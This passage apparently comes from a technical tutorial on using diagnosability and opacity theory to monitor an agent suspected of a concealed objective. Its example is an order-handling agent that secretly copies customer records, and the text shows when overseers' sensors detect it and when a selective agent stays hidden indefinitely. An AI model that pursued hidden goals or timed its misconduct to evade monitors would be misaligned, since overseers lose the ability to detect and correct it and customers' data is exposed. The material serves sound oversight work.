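- {N2, N3, D2, D3}
- {N0, N4, D0}
- {N1, N5, D1}
- {N2, N3, N6, D2, D3}

Each estimate on the list contains at least one honest state, so the overseer can never be certain that the agent has deviated, and the deviation is opaque. The list covers observations of every length because any further event leads to an estimate already on it.

Balun, Masopust and Osička compare this method with one that treats opacity as an inclusion between languages. For the order-handling agent, the second method directly checks whether P(L_D) ⊆ P(L_N).

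A selective agent watched through c and d is neither diagnosable nor opaque, so it fails both tests. *Diagnosability Verification for Automata and Petri Nets*, by Miao, Jančar and colleagues, gives a further test for such cases. It checks weak diagnosability, which is A-diagnosability stated without probabilities. The procedure pairs the agent's actual state with the set of honest states that still fit the observations. The system passes if every pair in which the agent has deviated can lead to a pair whose honest set is empty.

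For the selective agent, the honest set starts as {N0, N1, N2}, becomes {N3} after a copy, then {N4, N5, N6} when the order closes, and is empty after a second copy. The agent can always go on to copy in two consecutive orders, so it passes the test. An agent that could permanently return to honest behavior would fail, because the honest set would never become empty after that return.

### Secrets in the past

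K-step and infinite-step opacity concern earlier moments, so testing them requires observations from before and after the moment in question. The modeller calculates a forward estimate from what the overseer saw up to that moment. The later observations give a backward estimate, which is the set of all states from which the system could have produced them. To find the backward estimate, the modeller reverses every arrow in the automaton, starts with all states as possible, and reads the later observations from last to first. Only states in both estimates fit the whole record.

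The selective agent from the earlier example copies in its first, third and fourth orders, so the overseer sees cddcdc. At each of the first two copies, the forward estimate is E2, which contains N3 and D3.

| Copy in | Forward estimate | Seen afterwards | Which of N3 and D3 could produce it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | N3, D3 | ddcdc | Both | Unresolved |
| Third order | N3, D3 | dc | Only D3 | Made after the deviation |

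N3 cannot produce dc, because an honest agent that has just copied must first complete an order without a copy. The overseer could not have known this at the third order and learned it one order later.

To test a whole system for infinite-step opacity, the modeller repeats this for every possible record. Yin and Lafortune devised the two-way observer for this purpose. *Verification of infinite-step and K-step opacity Using Petri Nets* (2019) describes it as combining two estimators, one for the automaton and one for its reverse, and applies it to Petri nets. Under the criterion in *Transforming opacity verification to nonblocking verification in modular systems* (2019), every overlap between a forward and a backward estimate must be empty or contain a non-secret state. An empty overlap is harmless because no run of the system produces that combination of past and future.

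Balun and Masopust (2021), in *K-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, test the case where the overseer looks back at most K observations, without reversing the automaton. For each reachable estimate, they pair each secret state with the set of all non-secret states in that estimate and follow both forward for up to K visible events. If the set becomes empty while the run from the secret state can still continue, the overseer can infer that the system was in a secret state.

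In the earlier example, a receipt arrives after an order has closed and empties the non-secret set after one step, so the test confirms that the system is not 1-step opaque.

An overseer may also know that a system was in a secret state without knowing when. *Reduced-Complexity Verification for K-Step and Infinite-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Li, Hadjicostis and Li, 2023) gives an example in which three histories fit the observations abc. The system visits a secret state after a in one history, after b in another and after c in the third. For each moment, at least one history has the system in a non-secret state, so ordinary 2-step opacity holds. But every history includes a secret state, so the intruder knows that the system visited one. The stronger form of K-step opacity excludes this by requiring a single history that fits the observations and avoids secret states over the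 whole period. If an agent pursues a concealed objective on and off, its overseer would do well to check the stronger form too, because knowing that one of the last three orders was compromised is reason enough to recheck all three.

### What the results mean

When a deviation is permanent, the twin-plant and opacity tests together show whether it is always, sometimes or never visible.

| Can a deviating pair return to itself? | Does some estimate contain only deviating states? | Does the deviation show? |
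|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Always |
| Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Yes | No | Never |
| No | No | Impossible in a sound model |

The last row helps check the model. If no deviating pair can return to itself, every long deviating run must end in an estimate without honest states. A model with neither a loop nor such an estimate probably describes an agent that can deviate and then halt, or one that never deviates.

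A failed twin-plant test also produces a counterexample. During the search, the modeller records which pair and event led to each pair. Tracing these records back from the loop to (N0, N0) gives a sequence of steps, whose left and right halves are the two runs. For the always-copying agent with a, b and d visible, the runs are habcdabcd… and abdabd…. In *Diagnosability Testing with Satisfiability Algorithms*, Rintanen and Grastien combine the twin-plant construction with a different search method, rewriting the question as a logical formula and giving it to a general-purpose solver. A solution to the formula describes two look-alike runs.

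The counterexample is worth reading before anyone buys a sensor. If the modeller knows that its honest run is impossible, the model allows too much and needs a correction. If the honest run is realistic, the overseer can't distinguish it from the deviating run, and the events that occur in only one of the runs are the natural candidates for a new sensor to detect.

The first loop a search finds may not be the most important one. For the selective agent with c and d visible, in the shortest loop the agent deviates and then never copies, which does the firm no harm. A longer loop passes through (D0, N4) and back to (D0, N0), with one copy in every two orders. The modeller can find the most that a permanently hidden agent could take by comparing the copies per order in each loop. Here the maximum is one copy in two orders, the same limit that follows from the honest agent's habits.

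In principle, the structures that these tests search differ greatly in size. In the twin-plant test, the left copy has eleven possible states and the right copy has seven, so there are at most 77 pairs. The estimator may need any of the 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 non-empty sets of the eleven states. One more honest state would raise the limit on pairs to 12 × 8 = 96 but would roughly double the limit on estimates. For opacity, this worst case is probably unavoidable.

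For the order-handling agent, the estimator is smaller than the set of paired states, the reverse of what the limits suggest. With c and d visible, the estimator has only five estimates, while the two copies of the always-copying agent reach 38 pairs. E1 alone accounts for 18 of these pairs, because the left copy may be in any of E1's six states while the right copy is in any of E1's three honest states. A modeller with a small system and few hidden events may therefore find the diagnoser practical, with the advantage that the overseer can keep using it once the agent is at work.

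### Models that pass by mistake

The test is only as reliable as the model, and some modelling errors make a concealed objective look detectable when it is not. One such error is a state from which the agent cannot continue. Suppose the always-copying agent can also stop permanently after its first copy, through a step that no sensor registers. The overseer sees c and then nothing, which is also what it would see from an honest agent that has not yet closed the order, so the firm can never be certain that it has lost a record. The twin-plant test still finds no loop, because the left copy of the model has stopped moving. The deadline of seven events also holds, but only because a run that stops ends before reaching it.

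*A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* handles such states by adding a silent loop, an unobservable step from the state back to itself. The left copy can then keep moving forever without showing anything, and the test correctly fails. According to the paper, the loops do not change whether a system is diagnosable, since the overseer sees the same as before. For the agent that stops work, however, they change the test's verdict to the one the firm should want.

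Loops of hidden events cause a similar error. Suppose that after h the always-copying agent can search an archive any number of times while in D0, and that no sensor covers the archive. It can then deviate and search forever without opening another order. A modeller who checks only the loops in the diagnoser will miss this, because the diagnoser moves only on visible events and its five estimates are unchanged. The twin-plant test catches it, since the left copy can repeat the search while the right copy waits.

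The twin-plant test can err in the other direction if the modeller doesn't check which copy is moving. With only c visible, the right copy can handle one order after another without copying while the left copy, which has deviated, stays in D2. That loop does not show that the deviation can stay hidden, because the deviating run is not getting longer. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* therefore adds a condition for systems with hidden loops: at least one step in the loop must involve the deviating copy. This example also has a loop that meets the condition, because an honest agent that copies in every second order produces the same sequence of c's as a deviating agent that copies in every order.

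Both problems are easy to check for beforehand. Miao and colleagues point out that for a single automaton the checks take time proportional to its size. One pass through the reachable states finds any with no outgoing transitions, and a second pass that follows only hidden events finds any loops made up entirely of them.

Honest behaviour missing from the model is harder to find, because nothing in the model's structure shows that a step is absent. But after a passed test, a modeller can list the pairs at which the test's two copies get stuck and ask the people who do the work whether the honest agent has no other option there. For example, the always-copying agent passes because the two copies get stuck at (D2, N6), so the verdict depends on the claim that an honest agent never copies in two consecutive orders. If honest agents occasionally do, the extra step from N6 to N3 opens a loop from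 (D2, N6) through (D3, N3) and (D0, N4) back to (D2, N6), and the test fails.

Those people should also know how the sensors can fail. Suppose the log of closed orders sometimes loses an entry. An honest agent copies in one order, does not copy in the next, and copies again in the third, which should give the record cddc. If the log loses the second d, the overseer sees cdc and wrongly concludes that the agent has deviated. Sampath and colleagues treat a sensor that can fail as another component of the system, with its own normal and failed states. When the model includes the faulty log, the right copy can move past N6 unobserved, and the model no longer passes the test.

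Overlooking an option open to the deviating agent is at least as dangerous. A modeller who assumes that a thief always steals will leave out the step from D2 to D0 and calculate a deadline of seven events for an agent that can stay hidden indefinitely.

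## What the tests cost

Neither the twin-plant test nor the opacity test takes noticeable time on the order-handling agent, which has eleven states. The difference appears in larger models. With 1,000 states, the twin-plant test has at most a million pairs to examine, while the opacity test has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ estimates, a number with 302 digits. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, shows how much of this difference a better method could remove.

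Six classes of yes-or-no problems are enough to state the results:

- NL contains the problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, if it may guess and needs only one series of guesses to succeed.
- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of the input's length limits the number of steps.
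- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the problems for which every "no" has such a proof.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

Each of NL, P, NP, PSPACE and EXPSPACE contains the one before it, and coNP also lies between P and PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that all six differ, but they have proved only some of the differences, such as that PSPACE is smaller than EXPSPACE. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it. An efficient method for solving one complete problem would therefore yield an efficient method for every problem in the class.

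### Two runs or every run

Rintanen proved in *Diagnosers and Diagnosability of Succinct Transition Systems* that deciding whether a system fails to be diagnosable is NL-complete. A program that is allowed to guess can build the two look-alike runs one step at a time, discarding each step as it takes the next. It stores only the current pair of states, the pair at which it guesses that the loop begins, and a step counter, which together take about 60 bits for a model with 1,000 states. Every problem in NL is also in P, so an ordinary program that cannot guess still finishes in polynomial time.

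To refute opacity, a program has to show that there is a deviating run s that looks different from every honest run. Yin attributes the difficulty of checking opacity to this combination of "there is" and "every". The program can guess s, but it cannot check the honest runs one by one, so it has to track all the states that honest runs with the same observations may have reached. That takes one bit per state, or 1,000 bits in the example. This memory is polynomial, so opacity is in PSPACE, but the search may pass through exponentially many sets of states before it finds a revealing one.

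A weaker property confirms that the word "every" in the definition of opacity is what makes testing hard. A system is weakly opaque if *some* secret run looks like some non-secret run, so two runs are again enough to settle the question. Balun and Masopust (2019) proved in *On Opacity Verification for Discrete-Event Systems* that testing for weak opacity is only NL-complete.

This division suits the overseer because the most valuable guarantee, that every deviation will come to light, takes less computation to check. The harder question arises only when that test fails and the overseer wants to know whether the deviation sometimes shows or never does. A-diagnosability, which requires that every deviating run can still continue in a way that reveals the deviation, is also PSPACE-complete, according to *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems*.

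### Why opacity is hard to test

The hardness proof, which Balun and Masopust credit to Cassez and colleagues, shows that any test for opacity can also be used to settle an older question about automata, called universality. Suppose an automaton A has some accepting states, and the same event may lead from one state to several. A accepts a string of events if at least one run with that string ends in an accepting state, and A is universal if it accepts every string over its alphabet Σ. The proof turns the question of whether A is universal into one about opacity as follows.

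1. Some strings may lead nowhere in A. To prevent this, add one non-accepting state r that returns to itself on every event. Wherever a state has no step for some event, add a step to r. A accepts the same strings as before, and every string now leads to at least one state.
2. Let the overseer see every event. Declare the accepting states non-secret and all the others secret.
3. Suppose A accepts every string. Any string that can lead to a secret state can then also lead to an accepting one, so the overseer is never certain, and the system is opaque.
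4. Suppose instead that A rejects some string w. Because of the first step, w leads to at least one state, and every state it leads to is secret. An overseer who sees w is certain, so the system is not opaque.

A is therefore universal exactly when the system is opaque. The translation adds only one state, so a fast test for opacity would also give a fast test for universality.

Universality is PSPACE-complete because an automaton can detect errors in the record of a computation. Meyer and Stockmeyer's argument writes a computation as a string of successive memory snapshots. A fairly small automaton can accept every string that is not a correct record of a successful computation, because it only has to guess where one mistake is and check it. The mistake may be a wrong first snapshot, a memory cell that changes when it should not, or a missing result at the end. The automaton accepts every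 string exactly when no correct record exists, meaning the computation never succeeds. In the corresponding opacity problem, only a correct record of a successful computation reveals the secret, so finding out whether a revealing observation exists is as hard as carrying out the computation.

### Simpler models

These automata are contrived, which leaves open whether ordinary models are easier to test. Balun and Masopust looked for restrictions that would make current-state opacity easy to test. They call an automaton deterministic if it has one starting state and each event leads from a given state to at most one next state, as in the order-handling model.

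| Model | Events | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Three, one of them hidden | PSPACE-complete |
| Any finite automaton | One visible | coNP-complete |
| No cycles | Two or more visible | coNP-complete |
| No cycles | One visible | NL-complete |
| Every cycle is a self-loop | Two, both visible | PSPACE-complete |
| Deterministic, every cycle is a self-loop | Three, one of them hidden | PSPACE-complete |
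| Every cycle is a self-loop | One visible | NL-complete |

The result in the first row covers even models with fewer events than the order-handling agent has. Its proof joins several deterministic automata into one system. A hidden event moves the system from the starting state of one automaton to the starting state of the next, and once a visible event occurs, the system stays in the automaton it has reached. The overseer is uncertain only about which automaton is running, and that alone makes the problem PSPACE-complete.

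If the model has no cycles, a run has fewer events than the model has states, so a revealing observation is a short proof that the system is not opaque. This places the problem in coNP. The problem is still hard because it can encode satisfiability, the question of whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables. In the hardness proof, each string of zeros and ones stands for an assignment, and the secret path can produce all of these strings. For each clause, a non-secret path produces the assignments that violate it. The secret stays hidden exactly when every assignment violates some clause, which means the formula has no solution.

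If every cycle in a model is a self-loop, the system can repeat an event within a phase but can never return to an earlier phase. One example is an agent that goes through training, probation and regular work in that order. Even this restriction doesn't reduce the computation the tests need, unless the overseer sees only one kind of event.

Testing the other forms of opacity takes about as long, since Balun and Masopust showed in their 2021 comparison that each form converts into the others in polynomial time. They also gave a faster algorithm for infinite-step opacity, which involves looking back at earlier states. Its running time grows as about 2ⁿ, where n is the number of states, compared with 2²ⁿ for Yin and Lafortune's two-way observer. For eleven states, these factors are 2,048 and 4,194,304.

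A more useful restriction on hidden steps is the observer property, which Wong and Wonham introduced in 1996 and *On Algorithms verifying Initial-and-Final-State Opacity* draws on. It holds if hidden events never remove a visible option, meaning that any visible sequence that could follow what the overseer has seen can follow from every state the system may be in. The estimator then has no more states than the automaton. When a modeller tests opacity as an inclusion between languages, only the honest part of the model needs this property, and the deviating part can be as complicated as the modeller likes without making the test exponential. The honest order-handling agent has the property when the overseer sees c and d, because the hidden steps a and b do not commit the agent to copying or not copying. Its seven states yield only three estimates, {N0, N1, N2}, {N3} and {N4, N5, N6}.

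### Limits on faster algorithms

PSPACE-completeness alone does not determine how slow a test has to be. For a model with n = 100 states, an algorithm taking 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰ steps, but one taking 2 to the power √n would need 1,024. *Speed Me up if You Can* rules out the second kind under two assumptions about satisfiability. Nobody has proved them, but decades of failed attempts to disprove them are evidence in their favor. Under the exponential time hypothesis, satisfiability takes exponential time even if each clause has only three terms. Under the strong version, no method remains significantly faster than trying every assignment as clauses get longer.

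Under the first hypothesis, no algorithm tests opacity in less than exponential time, even with only two events. Under the strong version, no algorithm runs in time cⁿ for any c below √2, about 1.414. This does not rule out an algorithm that takes 1.5ⁿ steps, and whether one exists is an open problem. Such an algorithm would be much faster than one that takes 2ⁿ steps, but it would still need about 4 × 10¹⁷ steps for 100 states.

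The proof of the stronger bound turns a formula with n variables into an automaton with 2n + 2 states, which is opaque exactly when the formula has a solution. Each variable has two states, one for true and one for false. A particular pattern of events takes the automaton through all 2ⁿ assignments in order, like a binary counter. If an assignment satisfies the formula, or if the events depart from the pattern, a non-secret state enters the estimate and stays there. The overseer can become certain only if the count finishes without either happening. With 30 variables, the automaton has 62 states, and the shortest observation that could reveal the secret is 2³⁰ (more than a billion) events long.

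A verdict of "not opaque" can therefore mean little in practice, because a deviation that cannot show until a billion events have passed is effectively hidden. The secret in this construction is a starting state that the system never leaves, like D0 in the model of an agent that had its concealed objective from the start, so knowing that the objective is permanent does not make the test easier.

### Agents made of many parts

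A firm rarely employs a single agent. Ten order-handling agents with 11 states each have 11¹⁰ combined states, about 26 billion, although ten small tables describe them completely. *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* proves that testing opacity is EXPSPACE-complete for systems given as a list of parts. PSPACE is provably smaller than EXPSPACE, so no algorithm can test opacity for all such systems in polynomial memory.

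The proof uses six-state automata that each act as one digit of a binary number, so n of them can count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, and thirty can count past a billion. Together they can track positions in a memory of exponential size, which extends the argument about records of computations to far larger computations.

The test's complexity falls to PSPACE-complete if every hidden event is private, meaning it involves only one part. The overseer can then keep a separate estimate for each part, because no hidden event links them. For ten order-handling agents, that takes 110 bits instead of one bit for each of the 26 billion combinations. A firm that logs every hand-over between its agents meets this condition, even if much of what each agent does alone remains hidden.

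Testing diagnosability again takes less memory. The twin-plant search needs to store only a few combined states at a time, and each is a list with one entry per part, so polynomial memory is enough.

### Models written as programs

Engineers also save space by describing a system with variables instead of listing its states. Twenty yes-or-no variables, such as whether the agent has copied each of twenty customers' records, give 2²⁰ states, more than a million. Rintanen proved that testing diagnosability is PSPACE-complete for systems described this way. The twin-plant test still takes polynomial time in the number of states, but that number is now exponential in the length of the description.

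In the hardness proof, the system starts with either a hidden fault or a hidden harmless step. After the harmless step, it produces the visible event 1 forever. After the fault, it also produces 1s while running a program with limited memory, and it produces the event 2 if the program succeeds. The overseer detects the fault exactly when the program succeeds, so the test requires working out whether it will. A similar difficulty would arise with an agent that waits for a complicated condition before acting on its concealed objective, because the overseer would have to work out whether the condition will ever hold to know whether the deviation will ever show.

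A compact requirement can also be harder to check. In *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) express both diagnosability and opacity as formulas about what an observer knows. Checking such formulas is EXPSPACE-complete in general if they may refer to the past, as in "the observer knows that a fault has occurred". This is partly because two runs can end in the same state with different histories, so the checker has to track the relevant facts about the past as well as the state. The simple requirements in the order-handling example avoid this extra work because the example's states already record whether h has occurred.

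### Running the monitor

A system that takes little work to test in advance can still take a lot of memory to monitor. For example, suppose an agent handles 20 orders while the overseer sees which of them involve a copy. At the start, the agent privately picks one order, and at the end it reports whether it made a copy in that one. An honest agent tells the truth, while a deviating agent reports the opposite. The overseer can tell which kind of agent it is by checking the report against what it saw, but it can't know beforehand which order the report will concern, so it has to remember all 20.

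This is a version of an example by Rintanen. A monitor built as an automaton needs at least 2²⁰ (1,048,576) states, one for each possible combination of copies. The system needs fewer than 1,000, because the agent has to remember only the order it picked. The size of the system grows with the square of the number of orders, while the size of the smallest monitor grows exponentially.

The advantage of the large monitor is that it handles each observation in constant time. An overseer who can wait a little longer can store only the current estimate, which takes one bit for each state of the system, or fewer than 1,000 bits here. Rintanen warns that this method may be too slow for real-time diagnosis, but it is fast enough for a firm that reviews its logs overnight.

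The second method can also require a lot of computing resources when the model is written in variables. An estimate for 20 variables may require more than a million bits, and the size of the smallest automaton that does the same job can be doubly exponential in the length of the model's description.

The wait for detection can also be long. Rintanen describes a family of diagnosable systems in which the delay grows with the square of the number of states. In one with 100 states, the overseer would have to see about 4,850 events after the fault to be certain it had occurred. No diagnosable system of that size needs more than 4,950 events.

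### Systems that no algorithm can test

For some kinds of model, opacity is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. One such model is the timed automaton, whose steps depend on the readings of clocks that measure continuous time. Bollig and colleagues note that opacity is undecidable for timed automata because universality is. Diagnosability is much easier to decide for these automata. Rintanen cites a result by Tripakis that it is PSPACE-complete.

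Yin reports that opacity is also undecidable for general Petri nets, in which a place can hold any number of tokens. Such a net could model a firm with no upper limit on open orders. With no non-secret states, the only question is whether the system can reach a secret state. Even then, no fixed tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) limits the time needed to answer, according to Balun and Masopust's 2019 paper. They also note that language inclusion is undecidable for some systems with a stack, a memory that lets a program interrupt one task for another to any depth. There may therefore be no general test for an agent that can create subtasks within subtasks without limit.

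A modeller can make the problem decidable again by setting limits. For timed automata, Yin lists fewer clocks, a bounded period of time and discrete time steps. A cap on the number of open orders or the depth of subtasks does the same for the other models by making the number of states finite. The verdict then holds only within those limits. If the model allows at most 50 open orders, the test does not cover a deviation that needs 51.

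### Typical models

All these results describe the worst case, and practical models may rarely come close to it. In *Computational Issues Associated with the Implementation of Algorithms for Discrete Event Systems*, Bermeo Clavijo (2014) gives this as a reason to study average-case complexity as well. The order-handling agent is one example, with five estimates out of a possible 2,047.

In *Random Deterministic Automata With One Added Transition*, Carayol, Duchon and colleagues (2024) took a random deterministic automaton with n states and added one random transition, so that a single event in a single state could have two outcomes. For any fixed power of n, the probability that the smallest equivalent deterministic automaton has more states than that power stays above some positive constant as n grows. Hidden events create this kind of double outcome, so a single ambiguity can be enough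 to require an enormous estimator. But the constant may be small, and often the added transition has no effect because the system never reaches it.

More ambiguity can make the estimator smaller. *An Analysis of On-the-fly Determinization of Finite-state Automata* (2023) studies random automata in which each event has a fixed share of all possible steps between states. In these automata, the number of estimates is polynomial with high probability. If every event can lead from any state to any other, there are just two estimates, the starting state and the set of all states. An overseer can then compute the estimator very quickly but learns almost nothing from it.

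Tests on realistic models are better evidence than tests on random ones, because engineers don't build systems at random. Masopust and Osička compared five tools for checking initial-and-final-state opacity, where the secret is whether the system went from a particular starting state to a particular final state. Of the common forms of opacity, this one takes the most computation to check, and the known algorithms can take time on the order of 2 to the power n². The benchmarks draw on real data, and each tool had five minutes per model.

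| Tool | Non-opaque models left unsolved | Opaque models left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| limi | 1 | 4 |
| mata | 55 | 49 |
| faudes | 71 | 58 |
| trellis | 64 | 720 |
| vata | 583 | 518 |

The choice of tool greatly affects performance. Trellis stops as soon as it finds a revealing observation, so it does much better on non-opaque models than on opaque ones, where it has to complete the search. The tools limi, mata and vata treat the problem as language inclusion and save work by discarding sets of states that cannot affect the answer. On one automaton with five states and 13 events, trellis and faudes had not finished after 48 hours, whereas the inclusion tools needed less than a second. *On Algorithms verifying Initial-and-Final-State Opacity* leaves open why limi does so well, and suggests that a theoretically faster algorithm may exist.

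For other forms of opacity, the same paper puts the practical limit at models with a few hundred or a few thousand states, "far from industrial needs". A model of one clerk's routine would fit easily within that limit. Three order-handling agents whose hidden events are linked have 1,331 combined states, which might still fit, but a fourth agent raises the number to 14,641, which is beyond the limit.

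Comparable studies of diagnosability exist. *A survey on efficient diagnosability tests for automata and bounded Petri nets* (2013) compares polynomial tests by running time and by the number of states they build, and finds that how a test treats hidden steps strongly affects both. *Efficient diagnosability assessment via ILP optimization* uses a railway model as a benchmark. But Yin considers it poorly understood how much computation opacity tests need in practice, and calls for standard benchmarks, broader numerical studies and systematic comparisons of algorithms. A set of benchmarks useful to an overseer would have to include models of agents that can hold back, hand work to one another and wait for a condition before they act. Each of these abilities adds hidden choices to a model, and running times on a railway model are a poor guide to how much computation those choices add.

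## Choosing what to observe

The twin-plant test applies to a fixed list of sensors, but a firm usually has to decide which sensors to buy. Given a model of the agent, the events that sensors could register and the price of each sensor, the firm must find the cheapest set of events to watch that makes the deviation diagnosable. If all sensors cost the same, this is the smallest such set.

Adding a truthful sensor never makes detection worse. The overseer can erase the sensor's entries and recover the record it would have had without them, so it can still distinguish any two runs that it could distinguish before. It follows that if a set of sensors is not enough to detect the concealed objective, no subset of it is enough either.

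### The sensors the example needs

Sensors could register four of the order-handling agent's events, so the firm can choose among 15 non-empty sets of events to observe. For the always-copying agent, five tests are enough to settle all 15 sets.

| Events watched | Deviation diagnosable? | Other sets this settles |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and d | No | The six smaller sets without c |
| c | No | None |
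| a and c | Yes | Every larger set that contains both |
| b and c | Yes | Every larger set that contains both |
| c and d | Yes | Every larger set that contains both |

To detect a deviation, the overseer must observe at least two events, and only the three of the six possible pairs that include c are enough. The overseer needs c to see copies at all, but c alone shows only how many there have been, and honest agents copy records too. A second event shows the spacing between copies. For example, when d is also visible, the overseer sees one closed order between two copies if the agent has deviated and at least two if it is honest.

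The firm therefore has to buy the sensor for c at any price, and can then add whichever of the other three is cheapest. The delay is seven events with any of the three.

In other systems, the deadline changes which sensors the overseer needs. In *Fault Diagnosis with Static and Dynamic Observers*, Cassez and Tripakis describe a system that produces *a*, *b* and then *a* again after a fault, but only one *a* or one *b* without a fault. To detect the fault within two events, the overseer has to watch both *a* and *b*. An overseer who can wait for a third event needs to watch only *a*, because a healthy system never produces it twice.

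### Why the smallest set is hard to find

With 20 candidate events there are about a million sets to test, which takes 17 minutes at a millisecond per test. With 40 events it would take about 35 years. Yoo and Lafortune (2002) proved in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems* that deciding whether some set of a given size is enough is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the twin-plant test checks any proposed set in polynomial time.

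Cassez and Tripakis use cliques to give a shorter proof that the problem is hard. A clique is a group of points in a network that are all linked to each other, and deciding whether a network has a clique of a given size is NP-complete. They turn a network into a system as follows.

1. Each point of the network becomes an event.
2. For every two points without a link, such as a and b, the system has a deviating run that consists of h, a and b, followed only by hidden events.
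3. The honest system produces no visible events at all.

To detect the deviation consisting of a and b, the overseer must watch at least one of them. Any two unwatched events must therefore share a link, so the unwatched events form a clique. The overseer can omit n sensors exactly when the network has a clique of n points, so a fast method for choosing sensors would also find cliques quickly.

If the model measures continuous time, the problem of choosing what to observe is PSPACE-complete, according to *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010). Testing a single candidate set is already that hard in such models, and searching through the sets needs little extra memory because a program can test them one at a time and reuse the same memory.

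### Shortcuts and what they guarantee

A modeller with too many candidate sensors to test every set can start with all of them and try removing each in turn, keeping a sensor only if the system fails the test without it. This takes one test per sensor and ends with a set in which every sensor is needed to pass the test. Such a set is close to what Jiang, Kumar and Garcia (2003) call optimal in *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation*.

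Such a set can be much larger than necessary. Suppose a deviating agent always logs in to an archive and then exports records by one of nine routes, and an honest agent does neither. A sensor on the archive login is enough. But if the modeller removes that sensor first, the system still passes because the other nine sensors cover the nine routes, and the modeller then cannot remove any of them. For the order-handling agent, removal always ends with two sensors, whatever sequence the modeller follows.

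Another shortcut uses at most twice the minimum number of sensors in systems like those in the clique proof, where each deviation has two events and the overseer needs to see only one of them. The modeller picks any deviation that the sensors do not yet cover, watches both of its events and repeats until every deviation is covered. The picked deviations share no events, so any solution needs at least one sensor for each of them, and this method uses two.

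No such guarantee is likely to exist for sensor selection in general. *Approximating the minimal sensor selection for supervisory control* (2006) studies a related problem, in which a controller must observe enough to decide which events to block. It concludes that polynomial-time algorithms for good approximate solutions most likely do not exist, although an efficient approximation is possible in a special case. This result doesn't automatically carry over to diagnosis, but it is a reason to distrust any fast method claimed to guarantee a nearly smallest set of sensors. The paper also shows how to rewrite its problem as an integer program, which a modeller can give to general-purpose optimisation software.

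The order-handling agent shows one reason why quick methods fail. A greedy method adds whichever sensor helps most at each step. No single sensor changes the verdict by itself, so the method has no basis for picking c, even though it is the only sensor that every solution needs. Greedy methods work well when each new sensor adds less than the one before, but here the first sensor adds nothing and the second completes the proof.

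*On the Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Sensor Selection and Attack* (2020) reports a similar failure in Kalman filtering, where sensors take noisy measurements of continuous quantities. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimation error within any constant factor of the best possible, even if all sensors cost the same. Greedy selection can do arbitrarily badly in systems with only three states.

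### Sensors that cannot tell events apart

A sensor may register that one of several events has occurred without showing which. For example, a firm's log might have the same entry for copying a record and closing an order. Cassez and Tripakis describe such sensors with a mask, a rule that assigns each event either one of n signals or no signal. To test a mask, the modeller renames each event in the model after its signal and runs the usual test.

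One sensor that can't distinguish between two events can sometimes replace two sensors that each detect one of them. In one example, a faulty system produces *a* and then *b*, while a healthy one produces only *a* or only *b*. An overseer with a separate sensor for each event needs both to detect the fault. A single sensor that registers "*a* or *b*" is also enough, because only a faulty system triggers it twice.

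One signal is not enough for the order-handling agent, because the overseer could only count how often it occurs, as when it sees c alone. Two different signals can be enough, even if each covers several events.

| Events that give signal 1 | Events that give signal 2 | Events with no signal | Always-copying agent detected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | a, b and d | None | Seventh event after h |
| c and d | a | b | Eighth event |
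| a and c | b | d | Ninth event |

With c and d merged, the second copy at first looks like the closing of an order without a copy. The overseer recognises the copy one event later, when the order closes and produces the same signal again. With a and c merged and d unrecorded, the second copy looks like the opening of the next order until that order actually opens. The firm loses no extra records through either delay here, because the third copy comes only at the eleventh event.

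Finding the smallest number of signals is also NP-complete. Cassez and Tripakis prove this using graph colouring, in which linked points of a network must have different colours. Each point becomes an event. For each link between points u and v, the system has a stage where an honest run produces v then u, while a deviating run produces u then v. The overseer can tell these runs apart only if u and v give different signals, so a mask with n signals works exactly when n colours are enough to colour the network.

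### Switching sensors on and off

Some sensors are expensive to install and also have drawbacks each time they are used. *Dynamic Sensor Activation for Event Diagnosis*, by Wang, Lafortune and colleagues, mentions an unmanned aircraft that may need hours of flight to take a single measurement, and a radar station whose signals reveal its position. The overseer can use such sensors less by following a sensor policy, a rule for choosing which events to watch next based on the observations so far.

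Cassez and Tripakis illustrate the saving with a small automaton that produces a then b after a fault, and b then a otherwise. An overseer with fixed sensors has to watch both events throughout, but one with a policy can start by watching only a. When a occurs, it switches to watching only b. If b follows, the system is faulty, because in a healthy run b has already happened by then. Their shorter overview, *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010), puts the saving at half the energy.

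The overseer of the order-handling agent can't manage with one sensor at a time. Whichever single event it watches next, both an honest and a deviating agent can produce that event sooner or later. But it needs two sensors only for part of the time:

1. Watch c until the agent copies a record.
2. Watch d until that order closes.
3. Watch c and d until either occurs. A copy proves the deviation. If the order closes without one, the agent was still honest, and the overseer returns to step 1.

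Step 3 must come after the order with the copy has closed. An overseer who watched c and d immediately after a copy, then went back to watching c alone at the next event, would always see that order close and learn nothing, because its record would be cdcdcd… both for an agent that copies in every order and for an honest agent that copies in every second order.

The overseer cannot ignore the closing of the order with the copy and register only the next closing, because it would see nothing to tell it that the next order had begun. Wang and colleagues call a policy feasible if the overseer makes the same decision about an event after any two runs that look the same to it. Likewise, an overseer that switches every sensor off can never switch one on again, because no observation can prompt it to. The three-step policy is feasible, as is a variant that watches b instead of d in step 2.

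Cassez and Tripakis rate a policy by its average number of active sensors over a long run, in the worst case. For the order-handling agent, the worst case is an honest agent that copies in every second order and so produces seven events every two orders.

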